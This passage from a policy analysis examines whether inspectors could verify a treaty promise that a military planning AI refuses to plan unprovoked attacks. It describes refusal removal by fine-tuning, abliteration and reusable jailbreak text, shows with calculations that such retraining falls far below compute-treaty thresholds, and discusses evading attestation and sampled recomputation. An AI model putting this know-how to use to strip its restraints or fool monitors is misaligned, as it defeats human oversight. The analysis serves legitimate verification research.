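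Even if such a filter existed, it might not work, because filtered models can still use information they are given. A headquarters would routinely give its planning model maps, manuals and intelligence reports.

No published experiment has tested filtering on military planning. Computer security is the nearest case that Casper and colleagues discuss, because the skills for attacking a system overlap heavily with those for defending it. They list as an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability so closely tied to a useful one. They also report that filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for narrower scientific topics, and that one attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. Military planning looks harder to filter than computer security, because the same staff plans both attack and defence, often with the same units.

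Filtering would work much better for some other treaty restraints. A general staff's planning model doesn't need information on how to culture a pathogen or make a nerve agent. States could agree to keep that material out of pretraining and lose little, but they would have to retrain existing models from scratch.

Inspectors could also test such a promise in a way they could not test a trained refusal. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that it really lacks an ability. Inspectors could fine-tune a copy of the planning model on the forbidden subject, under supervision, and see how quickly it learns. If it answered expert questions after a few dozen steps, it had kept the knowledge. The state would have to let foreigners retrain a copy of its model, and the inspectors would need dangerous training material or a harmless substitute.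 The same test would be pointless for the promise not to plan an unprovoked attack, because both sides already know that the model can plan one.

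## gpt-oss: how far the results carry over to a state's own models

Most people who have removed restraints from AI models were academics or hobbyists with small budgets. A state would have far more to spend, but its model might also be larger than the ones they worked on and built for different work. The closest published parallel to a state's position is a study by OpenAI. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models with about 20 and 120 billion weights, in August 2025, the company retrained the larger one to find out how dangerous a well-funded, skilled attacker could make it.

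### OpenAI plays the attacker

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers usually judge a downloadable model by how often the released version refuses, although an attacker can change that version. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, the means to collect specialised material and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. A state that built its own planning model could, so it would be stronger than this attacker.

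The team trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and also tried to make it better at biology and hacking. The two efforts had very different results.

Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions. Outsiders soon did something similar. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions with the refusals removed appeared after the release.

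Adding skill was harder. In biology, the retrained model improved substantially on many tests, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of this to the model no longer refusing and making better use of a web browser. On one set of questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The retrained model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

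The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, which require many steps in sequence, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed because it used its time and tools poorly and stopped too soon, and a short period of specialised training didn't fix these problems.

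Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's own o3 and with three downloadable Chinese models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3. It was generally the best of the downloadable models at biology, by a small margin. The team hadn't retrained the Chinese models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's advantage over them.

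OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat. The conclusion helped OpenAI decide to release the model, but Özcan and colleagues object that the company reached it under its own rules, without outside oversight. The finding about refusals deserves more trust, because it was awkward for a company about to publish the weights.

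The finding about skill is also out of date. Anthropic's 2026 tests of GLM-5.3 raised concerns about the hacking ability of a downloadable model, so the gpt-oss results can't be treated as an upper limit on what such models can do. But unlocking an ability a model already has is still much easier than giving it a new one, so removing a planning model's refusals won't help much if it plans badly.

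A general staff might do better than OpenAI at adding the missing skill. Wallace and colleagues list their small amount of expert material as a limitation. Their hacking exercises, for example, included no previously unknown flaws in real software. A general staff has decades of real plans and exercises, and officers who can judge whether a new plan would work.

### Larger models

An inspector's test shows what a model will do with its restraint in place. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much more the same model will do without it. The researchers measure a model's knowledge, *a*, as the share of harmless multiple-choice questions related to weapons that it answers correctly. They measure its compliance, *c*, as the share of openly dangerous requests that it goes along with. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how much dangerous help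 a user could get. The safety gap is the difference in that product after someone has removed the restraint:

gap = *a*′*c*′ − *ac*

Here *a*′ and *c*′ are the scores of the stripped model.

The team tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Removing the restraint hardly affected the models' knowledge, so the gap is approximately *a*(*c*′ − *c*) and grows with that knowledge. The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly, and the largest about 85%. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% for both Llama models, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest.

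The real difference in knowledge is probably bigger than that. Random guessing would get 25% of these four-option questions right, and the largest model scores twice as far above 25% as the smallest. FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, describes the same pattern for chemistry.

The results for the original models are worse for an inspector. Larger models had more knowledge but also refused more reliably, so the product *ac* stayed roughly constant, below 0.05 for most of them. An inspector who measured only the help a model gives with its restraint on would rate a very large model about as safe as a tiny one. Two certificates could therefore look alike even though one state would gain far more than the other by removing the restraint.

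The measure is crude because answering a harmless question about a pathogen is much easier than giving working advice on a weapon, and the researchers acknowledge that they may overestimate what a model stripped of its safety training can do. They tested only two families of models, neither of which had special protection against tampering. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 points out of 100, though by less in the larger models. Removing the refusal direction had little effect on quality, but the researchers could not try it on the 405B model with their eight chips.

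Still, size alone is no longer a good reason to doubt that the results carry over. TamperBench's main tests stopped at 8 billion weights, but other researchers have removed refusals from models with 70, 120 and 405 billion. None of them found that a larger model's refusals persisted in a way that would help an inspector.

### The strongest open models of late 2026

In autumn 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model with roughly 3 trillion weights, several times larger than any model in the FAR.AI study. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material related to hacking from the model's training to limit what others could do with the weights.

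The company compared the model with a similar version that had no such limits. On the company's own hacking test, the limited version scored 81.0% and the other 90.5%, though nobody has independently verified these figures. If they are right, the filtering lowered the score by only about a tenth, and the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor. That supports the suspicion that filtering works poorly when a dangerous skill overlaps with a useful one, as attack planning does with defence. OpenAI got an even weaker result with gpt-oss. It roughly halved several sets of biology material in the model's pretraining, but Wallace and colleagues found that this made no clear difference to the model's biology scores.

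Kimi K3.1 Pro also refuses harmful requests, but its safeguards can be bypassed. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, asked it directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied 0.3% of the time. When they added a short piece of text that could be reused for every request, it complied up to 99.4% of the time. An inspector who only asked directly would have seen it refuse almost every request.

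Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports a similar weakness in two earlier Kimi models. Mindgard, which sells security testing, got them to discuss biological weapons and assassinations, but did not establish whether the information would work. Moonshot said it was reviewing the findings.

The Kimi tests varied the prompts and left the weights unchanged, so they don't measure how well the restraint would survive retraining. Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3, which removed most of that model's refusals, is more relevant to that question. But the Kimi results are evidence against the hope that a much larger model, from a company that says it takes the danger seriously, would start with a much firmer restraint.

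### From chat models to military systems

The objection that a planning model is a different kind of system is harder to answer. Nearly all the experiments tested whether chat models refused written requests, usually about crime or weapons. FAR.AI designed its toolkit for chat models and warns that models built for other tasks may need a different version.

FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI ran the nearest thing to a military test. Their military version of gpt-oss-20b refused nearly all of the veterans' questions, so they suppressed its refusals with abliteration at many strengths. The table shows a selection of these strengths. The last two columns give the average change in score from the unedited model on ten military tests and seven general ones.

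| Strength of the edit | Veterans' questions answered | Military tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | – | – |
| Light | 39.2% | −0.1% | −0.9% |
| Moderate | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| Strong | 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| Very strong | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| Strongest | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

A moderate edit seems to do little damage to the model's abilities, as in the earlier studies of abliteration. Removing the last refusals did much more damage, and it hurt military skills much more than general ones. The losses also varied between military subjects. When the edited model answered 93.1% of questions, its score on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 24%, while its score on a military cyber test fell by only 4%. Most other studies checked only general ability, so they may have missed this kind of damage.

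This is the best evidence that removing refusals would significantly weaken a military's model, but the loss may not be much of an obstacle. FitzGerald and colleagues made the edit using a standard set of general requests, and a military could instead use requests from its own work, which might do less damage. Fine-tuning may also do less damage than this kind of edit. OpenAI used it to get the larger gpt-oss model's refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities, though it did not run military tests. EdgeRunner builds models for soldiers, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that editing is only a stopgap.

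The choice of starting model also mattered. EdgeRunner's other military model, built on a model from Mistral AI, refused 33.8% of the veterans' questions without any such edit, far fewer than the one based on gpt-oss. A military can therefore reduce refusals by choosing a starting model that refuses less often.

A soldier might legitimately ask any of these questions. Neither FitzGerald and colleagues nor the other experimenters asked the models to start a war. To recognise an unprovoked attack, a model would have to rely on its users for the political facts. They could give it a false account, so a restraint against such attacks might fail even if nobody changed the weights.

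A planning system would probably also work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps using databases, maps and other software. A chat model refuses by writing a sentence, but an agent would have to recognise partway through a task that the supply schedule it is writing belongs to an invasion, when each step might look harmless by itself. The hacking exercises in the gpt-oss study did involve agents, but gpt-oss never refused them, so they provide no evidence about removing an agent's restraint. Mindgard says that one of the Kimi models, once past its safety rules, could let hackers run code on any computers connected to it. The lost restraint would then affect actions as well as words, but the company describes this as a possibility.

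Developers may find a way to train agents that makes their restraint harder to remove. A model that learned to check the purpose of a whole operation might rely on many more of its weights than one that learned to begin its answers with an apology. Nobody has shown this, and the evidence on ordinary refusals gives little reason to expect it. It is more likely that an agent's restraint is less reliable from the start, which would make the certificate weaker on the day of the inspection without making it last any longer.

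### Versions that never had the restraint

All of this assumes that the state has to remove the restraint from the model the inspectors tested. A state that trained the model itself may find it easier to use a version from before the restraint was added. This would work even if the restraint were impossible to remove.

Developers routinely save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a failure or compare stages. OpenAI ran its gpt-oss study on a version from shortly before the final one, so it must have kept at least one such copy. For the comparison in biology, it used a "helpful-only" version of o3, which does not refuse requests. Wallace and colleagues don't explain whether that version dates from before o3's safety training or whether someone removed the refusals later. The difference hardly matters to an inspector, because in either case the developer has a capable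 model without refusals alongside the one it offers to the public.

Moonshot's comparison model is another, more surprising example, because an unfiltered version exists only if somebody pays to train it. Moonshot had one because it wanted to measure what the limits did. A state that agreed to filter its model might want the same measurement, perhaps even to prove to inspectors that the filtering had worked, and it would then have the unfiltered model as well.

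An early copy is more useful the later the developer added the restraint. If the copy is only a base model, the general staff would still have to train it to follow instructions. But if the staff built a complete planning model and added the treaty restraint last, a copy saved just before that step would be a finished planner that had not been trained to refuse to plan attacks.

A state could quite plausibly work in this order, given what military users want. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that armed forces should train their own models without the examples that teach a model to refuse military questions. They would keep some other safety training and remove only the behaviour that stops soldiers from doing their jobs. A state that followed this advice and then signed a treaty would have to add one narrow restraint to a model that otherwise does what officers ask.

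Governments can also get special versions of models from commercial suppliers. In June 2025, Anthropic announced a set of models for American national security agencies (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, they "refuse less when engaging with classified information", and customers might use them for work such as strategic planning. Anthropic says in another announcement that Claude is part of mission workflows on classified networks. The Department of Defense has since stopped using the company's products, but another supplier could provide similar models to the American government or any other.

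Anthropic's announcement shows that a government can have a version of Claude with different refusals from the public one, and that only people in classified environments can use it. A foreign inspector would therefore learn very little from tests of the public Claude about how often the government version refuses. But getting a model to discuss secret documents with analysts cleared to read them does not imply that it would be willing to plan a war, and Anthropic says the government models went through the same safety testing as its others.

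A state that only downloaded its model has fewer earlier versions to fall back on, though some developers also publish the base model, as Meta did with Llama. A treaty is harder to verify when the state built its own model, because inspectors would have to account for every version it saved during training, and they would learn nothing about the others by sealing the one they tested.

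## Treaty limits on computing, and why this retraining falls below them

Inspectors who cannot account for every version of a model could also watch the state's computers, since nobody can train a model without them. Under either of two detailed proposals from 2025, inspectors would see much of what a state does with its AI chips. But they would probably not catch a general staff that retrained its planning model to stop refusing, because that retraining takes about a millionth of the computing that would trigger the stricter proposal's ban on fine-tuning.

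### A ban on large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building an AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, because they think doing so could lead to human extinction. MIRI, where they work, published a shorter summary in May 2026. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their treaty instead limits the computing used in training, which is easier to define and measure.

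The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a strict limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much. The European Union requires safety evaluations only above 10^25 FLOP, as Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

The treaty sets a lower limit for fine-tuning, 10^23 FLOP, aimed at models that already exist when it takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many have public weights. Scher and colleagues think it is too late to stop people from using these models, but still possible to stop anyone from making large changes to them.

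For any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty requires the state to disclose its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve the run in writing before it starts. Below 10^22, states and companies can train without oversight or approval. The draft counts fine-tuning as training, so its definition covers retraining a planning model, but this retraining falls below the threshold, and the draft deliberately doesn't regulate runs that small.

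The draft also requires states to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that this many chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a banned run on unregistered chips would be very slow.

### Checking the use of thousands of chips

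*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, covers how inspectors could check whatever rules states agree on, but takes no position on what the limits should be. Each state would declare its large clusters and what it had used them for, including the models, data and code. Inspectors would check that the declared uses were genuine and allowed, and that there were no undeclared ones. For example, they could rerun part of a declared job on computers that both sides trust, and add up the chips' working time to see whether enough was unaccounted for to run a forbidden job.

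Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Their examples of rules that inspectors could check include limits on military models and a norm that widely used models should uphold international agreements. A promise that a planning model will refuse to plan an unprovoked attack is similar to these rules.

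However, the methods are designed to check computing that uses thousands of high-end chips over several months. Baker and colleagues chose this scope because checking smaller uses would require more precise methods and intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware. For example, they say inspectors could verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a state could break the stricter rule with very little computing. A hundred examples that teach a model to stop refusing are a tiny share of its training data, so inspectors could miss them.

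Sampling is far too imprecise to detect this retraining. Two thousand chips running for two months do about 40 million times as much computation as retraining a 70-billion-weight model would take. Baker and colleagues warn that random sampling may not reliably distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

The treaty limits would cover use of the retrained model if it kept thousands of chips busy for months, but a planning staff may need only a few chips. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a small cluster. Baker and colleagues think that devices that intercept data and security features built into chips might work for small deployments too. They doubt that the other methods would work, because a small deployment could fall within the sensors' margin of error and few people would know about it.

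### Five minutes on one chip

The usual estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of FLOP, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens the model reads in training. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce the model's prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all.

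Suppose the planning model has 70 billion weights, and the staff fine-tune it on 100 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them five times. The model reads 100 × 500 × 5 = 250,000 tokens, so

*C* = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.5 × 10^5) ≈ 10^17 FLOP

An H100 can do up to 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the precision Scher and colleagues use for counting. Training software never reaches full speed, so this estimate assumes 40%, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. At that rate, one chip would finish the retraining in under five minutes. The table gives the same calculation for a model with a trillion weights.

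| | 70 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed | 1.05 × 10^17 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Share of the fine-tuning limit (10^23) | 1/950,000 | 1/67,000 |
| Share of the level that needs approval (10^22) | 1/95,000 | 1/6,700 |
| Working time, counted as one chip | 4.4 minutes | 63 minutes |

The least certain assumption is the number of examples needed. A hundred were enough for the chat models that Yang and colleagues tested, but those had at most 13 billion weights, and nobody has tried to remove a restraint against planning attacks this way. This uncertainty hardly matters, because the staff could use more than 9 million examples of the same length on the smaller model, or about 670,000 on the larger one, each also read five times, before they needed approval. Trial and error wouldn't change the result either. Forty attempts on the 70-billion-weight model,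 as many as the TamperBench team made for each kind of tampering, would still take less than a two-thousandth of 10^22 FLOP.

Some of the other assumptions make the estimate too high. Training a low-rank adapter takes about a third less computing, because the main weights don't change. Many of the largest models also use only some of their weights for each token.

Memory is a tighter constraint for the larger model. A trillion weights need about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, which is too much for one chip but just under the 1,280 gigabytes at which a cluster must be registered. Retraining all of the weights would take several times more memory, so the state would have to use a registered site. The run would still be far too small to need approval there.

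More ambitious retraining comes closer to the limits. O'Brien and colleagues used about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP when they tried to teach a model the biology that its developers had filtered out. Training a trillion-weight model on the same amount of text would take almost a fifth of 10^22 FLOP. If a chip costs 3 dollars an hour to rent, the million-dollar budget in Wallace and colleagues' study would buy nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about five times the fine-tuning limit. So the draft treaty might well cover an expensive effort to give a model new skills, but it would not cover cheap fine-tuning to stop the model refusing. An activation edit would not count towards the limit, because it involves no training.

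### Lowering the limit

To catch the retraining of the 70-billion-weight model, states would have to lower the threshold for approval from 10^22 FLOP to about 10^17, a factor of 100,000. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a single H100 would do that much computation in less than two minutes. A student might, as an exercise, train a very small model from scratch, with 100 million weights and a billion tokens of text. That takes six times as much computation as the lowered threshold, so under the draft's rules inspectors would have to read the student's data and approve the run in writing.

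Any threshold low enough to catch the forbidden retraining would also catch routine updates, so the size of a run wouldn't help inspectors tell the two apart. If the staff taught the planning model about a new aircraft with 10,000 examples of 500 tokens, read once, they would use about 20 times as much computing as the forbidden retraining.

Monitoring the chips' behaviour is unlikely to help much in detecting this retraining either. Fine-tuning that removes safety training performs the same operations on the same hardware as ordinary fine-tuning, and differs mainly in the content of the examples. Scher and Thiergart expect that, even for large training runs, it would be difficult to identify a chip's activity from measurements such as power use if a state were trying to hide it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, Scher (2025)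 also acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish benign AI activity from dangerous activity.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. The chips could still answer users' requests, which takes little data, but they couldn't take part efficiently in a training run spread over many such groups. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data freely with one another but very little with anything outside the group. Such a limit wouldn't hinder a job that fits on one chip.

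Inspectors would therefore have to read the training examples themselves, and a general staff's examples would contain real plans. The draft treaty lets inspectors see training data, under supervision and with a record of who looked at what, but only for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Extending this to every small update would regularly expose a state's military thinking to rival officers. Few states would accept that in return for a promise about one kind of request.

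Even a good automatic screening test would produce mostly false alarms, because so few updates would be breaches. Suppose a state's armed forces update their models 10,000 times a year, and one update removes a restraint. A test that flags 99% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary updates would raise about 100 false alarms and probably catch the one breach. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site) per country each year, unless its Executive Council changes the number. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to approve each inspection, even of their own sites.

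Baker and colleagues suggest responses to ambiguous findings that range from requesting clarification to temporarily shutting down the computers. With a hundred false alarms a year, inspectors could use only the mildest of these in most cases. Even a confirmed loss of restraint could be an accident, as the experiments with harmless fine-tuning showed.

### Registering every chip

States could instead register all their AI chips, even where only a few are kept together. Scher and colleagues estimate how long it would take to find clusters of different sizes and how quickly each could perform 10^22 FLOP.

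| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | When states would have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | Never |

Leaving out single chips makes sense if the aim is to prevent large training runs, because one chip would take almost four months to reach the level that requires approval. But the same chip could retrain the planning model in five minutes.

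Finding single chips would be very hard. Large data centres show up in satellite images and electricity records, but one H100 draws only about as much power as an average American home. Scher and colleagues expect that even clusters of just under 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and inspectors could not trace those through sales records. Their draft allows for a lower registration threshold, such as 8 chips, but they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

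Scher and Thiergart write that "it may be necessary to monitor even relatively small data centers", but they have much larger sites in mind. They worry that a state could combine several sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, to do one large training run in secret. The debate in 2026 is still mostly about that danger. Rahman argues that the 16-chip line is not enough to prevent it, and recommends limiting memory as well as computing power. Barnett warns that lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters would make tracking harder and more intrusive. He also thinks states should still allow some training runs that use little computing power.

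A complete register would show where the chips were, but not what each had done in a particular five minutes. The register would probably be least complete where the planning model runs. Barnett expects that states may refuse to include sensitive military data centres, and Scher and colleagues would give inspectors less physical access to such sites to make the treaty more acceptable. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. This would prevent the retraining, but it would also leave the general staff without a planning model.

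### What the limits are for

Both proposals focus on large-scale computing because very capable models have needed it. Removing a refusal does not make a model more capable, so it would be unfair to fault either proposal for missing it. Scher and Thiergart write that the size of a pretraining run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and that states may eventually have to coordinate on the fine-tuning and use of models as well. Baker and colleagues say that they leave out small-scale uses, and acknowledge that a powerful model might be dangerous even when few people use it.

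Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it, including by retraining, to cause catastrophic harm, even if it is harmless as released. A treaty based on this definition would prevent states from training any model that would be catastrophically dangerous without its trained refusals, so removing the refusals from a permitted model could not cause catastrophic harm.

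This is a reasonable way to deal with superintelligence, but it doesn't solve the problem of the planning model. A model doesn't have to be superintelligent to help plan an invasion, and Scher and colleagues would let states keep using their existing models. Preventing such help would require a separate promise about behaviour and another way to check it. The two kinds of rule could work together, since limits on training would restrict how capable a planning model could become, and so how much a state could gain by removing the model's restraint.

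## Sealing the inspected model and proving which model is running

Inspectors are unlikely to notice five minutes of retraining on one chip. They could instead try to verify that the general staff is still using the exact model they tested, so that the staff could use a retrained copy only in secret.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) distinguishes inspecting a system from "sustained verification", which means confirming that the system stays compliant afterward. An inspection gives certainty only in the very short term, because a state can change the software as soon as the inspectors leave. A treaty therefore needs both. Mittelsteadt was writing about whether an AI in a machine such as a military drone could control functions such as firing a weapon, rather than about how a language model behaves, but one of his tools, the cryptographic hash, works on any file.

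### A fingerprint for a file

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and the same file always produces the same fingerprint. Suppose a model has only four weights: 12, 7, 30 and 5. A toy hash function might multiply them by 1, 2, 3 and 4, add the results and keep the last two digits. That gives 12 + 14 + 90 + 20 = 136, so the fingerprint is 36. If someone changes the third weight to 31, the sum becomes 139 and the fingerprint 39. An inspector who had recorded 36 would know the file had changed.

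With this toy function, it is easy to find different weights that give the same fingerprint. Changing the first weight to 14 and the second to 6 gives 14 + 12 + 90 + 20, which is again 136. With a real cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find two files with the same fingerprint or work out a file from its fingerprint. Mittelsteadt ran the Book of Genesis through SHA-256 and got a string of 64 characters. Inspectors could take home a similar string for the planning model without learning any of the state's secrets.

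Even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different hash, or fingerprint. Comparing hashes therefore reveals tampering and can confirm that two files are the same, but it can't show how much they differ or whether the difference matters. Rounding off one weight and training away every refusal would each produce an unrelated new hash.

Hash functions sometimes turn out to have flaws, but Mittelsteadt thinks a state is extremely unlikely to be able to forge a match with one of the best. A bigger problem is making sure the inspectors hash the right thing. He suggests fitting a system with a device that hashes its code from time to time and broadcasts the result. For a language model, the device would have to examine what the chips are running, because an adapter or an edit to the model's internal signals can change its behavior without changing the stored file.

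### Chips that report what they are running

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such a device into the hardware. Each AI chip and its memory would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip, called a guarantee processor. Everything going in or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could then make signed statements about what the AI chip was doing.

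To check the planning model by attestation, the inspectors might send a random number to the guarantee processor. The processor would hash the weights and software on the AI chip, add the random number and sign the result with a secret key that never leaves the enclosure. The inspectors would then check the signature and compare the hashes with those on the certificate. The random number shows that the answer isn't a recording of an old one. If the hashes cover everything that affects the calculation, they would also reveal an adapter or an edit made while the model runs.

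If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key, so the chip could no longer sign anything. The enclosure could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as report. For example, a developer could encrypt a model so that only approved chips could run it, and only with its safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading AI developer could share a model with another state this way, so that the state could use the model privately but not change it. This would suit a general staff that got its planning model from abroad. A state that trained its own model would already have an unencrypted copy, unless it had trained the model entirely on chips that enforced the same rule.

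None of this works unless both sides trust the guarantee processor, the enclosure and the factories that made them. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and letting all parties monitor the supply chain. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, doubts that this would be enough for rival states. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any parts, and that this is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

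Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but several technical problems remain and early versions may have to be less secure. They consider military uses more speculative. It would be very hard, for example, to ensure that nobody replaced one of these chips in a drone once a conflict began. A planning model in a data centre might be easier to guard, but inspectors would still have to make sure that the chip they queried was the one the officers were using.

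Nvidia already offers a simpler form of attestation for its H100 and B200 chips, and Google's cloud service sells another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that attestation for models in everyday use is two to three years away. The basic technology is ready, but none of the four large providers in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) yet offers attested answers through the services customers use to reach its models.

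### Recomputing a sample of the answers

Cankaya wants to avoid relying on any chip that both sides have to trust. His design uses the fact that a computer with the same weights, request and settings should be able to reproduce a model's answer. If the general staff has given the planning model's work to a retrained version, the certified weights will usually produce a different answer.

The inspectors first install network taps, simple devices that copy all data entering or leaving a group of AI computers. The taps hash this data and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the state keeps the data. The hashes commit the state to a record of everything these computers received and sent, without revealing any of it.

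Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The state must supply the matching data, and the model that supposedly generated it, in a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room has at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the state, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes, runs the request again and compares the new answer with the recorded one. It also checks that the model is on an approved list. If all the sets agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides see exactly what is sent.

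The parts that both sides must trust are much simpler than a chip. One is an optical splitter, which can be as basic as two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one is split between both. Either side can inspect a splitter like this under a microscope.

The inspectors would not have to check every answer. If a share *f* of the answers came from an unapproved model, the chance that *n* random checks would include at least one of them is

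1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of answers come from the wrong model, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. Cankaya assumes that a state wants to cheat without ever getting caught, so inspectors need to catch it only once.

Inspectors are much less likely to catch rare cheating. Suppose the planning model gives a million answers a year, and a retrained version gives 50 of them, all for one attack plan. Checking 300 answers would have about a 1.5% chance of finding any of the 50. For a 95% chance, the inspectors would have to recompute about 58,000 answers, nearly 6% of the total. That might be feasible, but they would also have to do it quickly, because a state that is about to start a war may not care if they discover the cheating a month later. Mittelsteadt's standard for verification, borrowed from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, is that it should reveal a militarily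 significant violation in time to respond.

In Cankaya's design, the computers in the sealed room can also examine the model's answers, so they could look for attack plans that an officer obtained from the approved model by finding a wording that got past its restraint. Attestation would miss such plans, and Cankaya regards forbidden use of an approved model as the hardest violation to detect. But the computers could not always tell from a plan whether the attack was unprovoked, and the general staff would have to let its war plans into a room with a rival's computers. Cankaya acknowledges that leaking even a few bits of information from that room could matter.

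A failed check doesn't prove cheating either, since a hardware fault or a mistake in the recorded settings could also cause a mismatch. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation, but that a state could exploit inspectors who routinely excused faults. He wants the two sides to test the system for false alarms and agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch, but leaves the details open.

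Guards also have to monitor who enters the data centre and make sure that the computers can communicate only through the taps. The inspectors could optionally fill a computer's memory with random data and ask for parts of it back, to show that it has no room left for anything hidden, such as an adapter.

Cankaya thinks most of this could be built from existing components and added to existing data centres within weeks or months. But nobody has built the whole system, and he asks experts to point out mistakes in his draft. Open questions include how to install the taps securely and what kind of alarm could withstand interference by a hostile state.

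### Fine-tuning that others can audit

Attestation and recomputation both compare the model in use with a fixed, approved file. A general staff will want to update its model, and inspectors will then need to know how the new file was made. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that could help. Its system, AFTUNE, is designed for companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model and want to check whether the provider did what they paid for.

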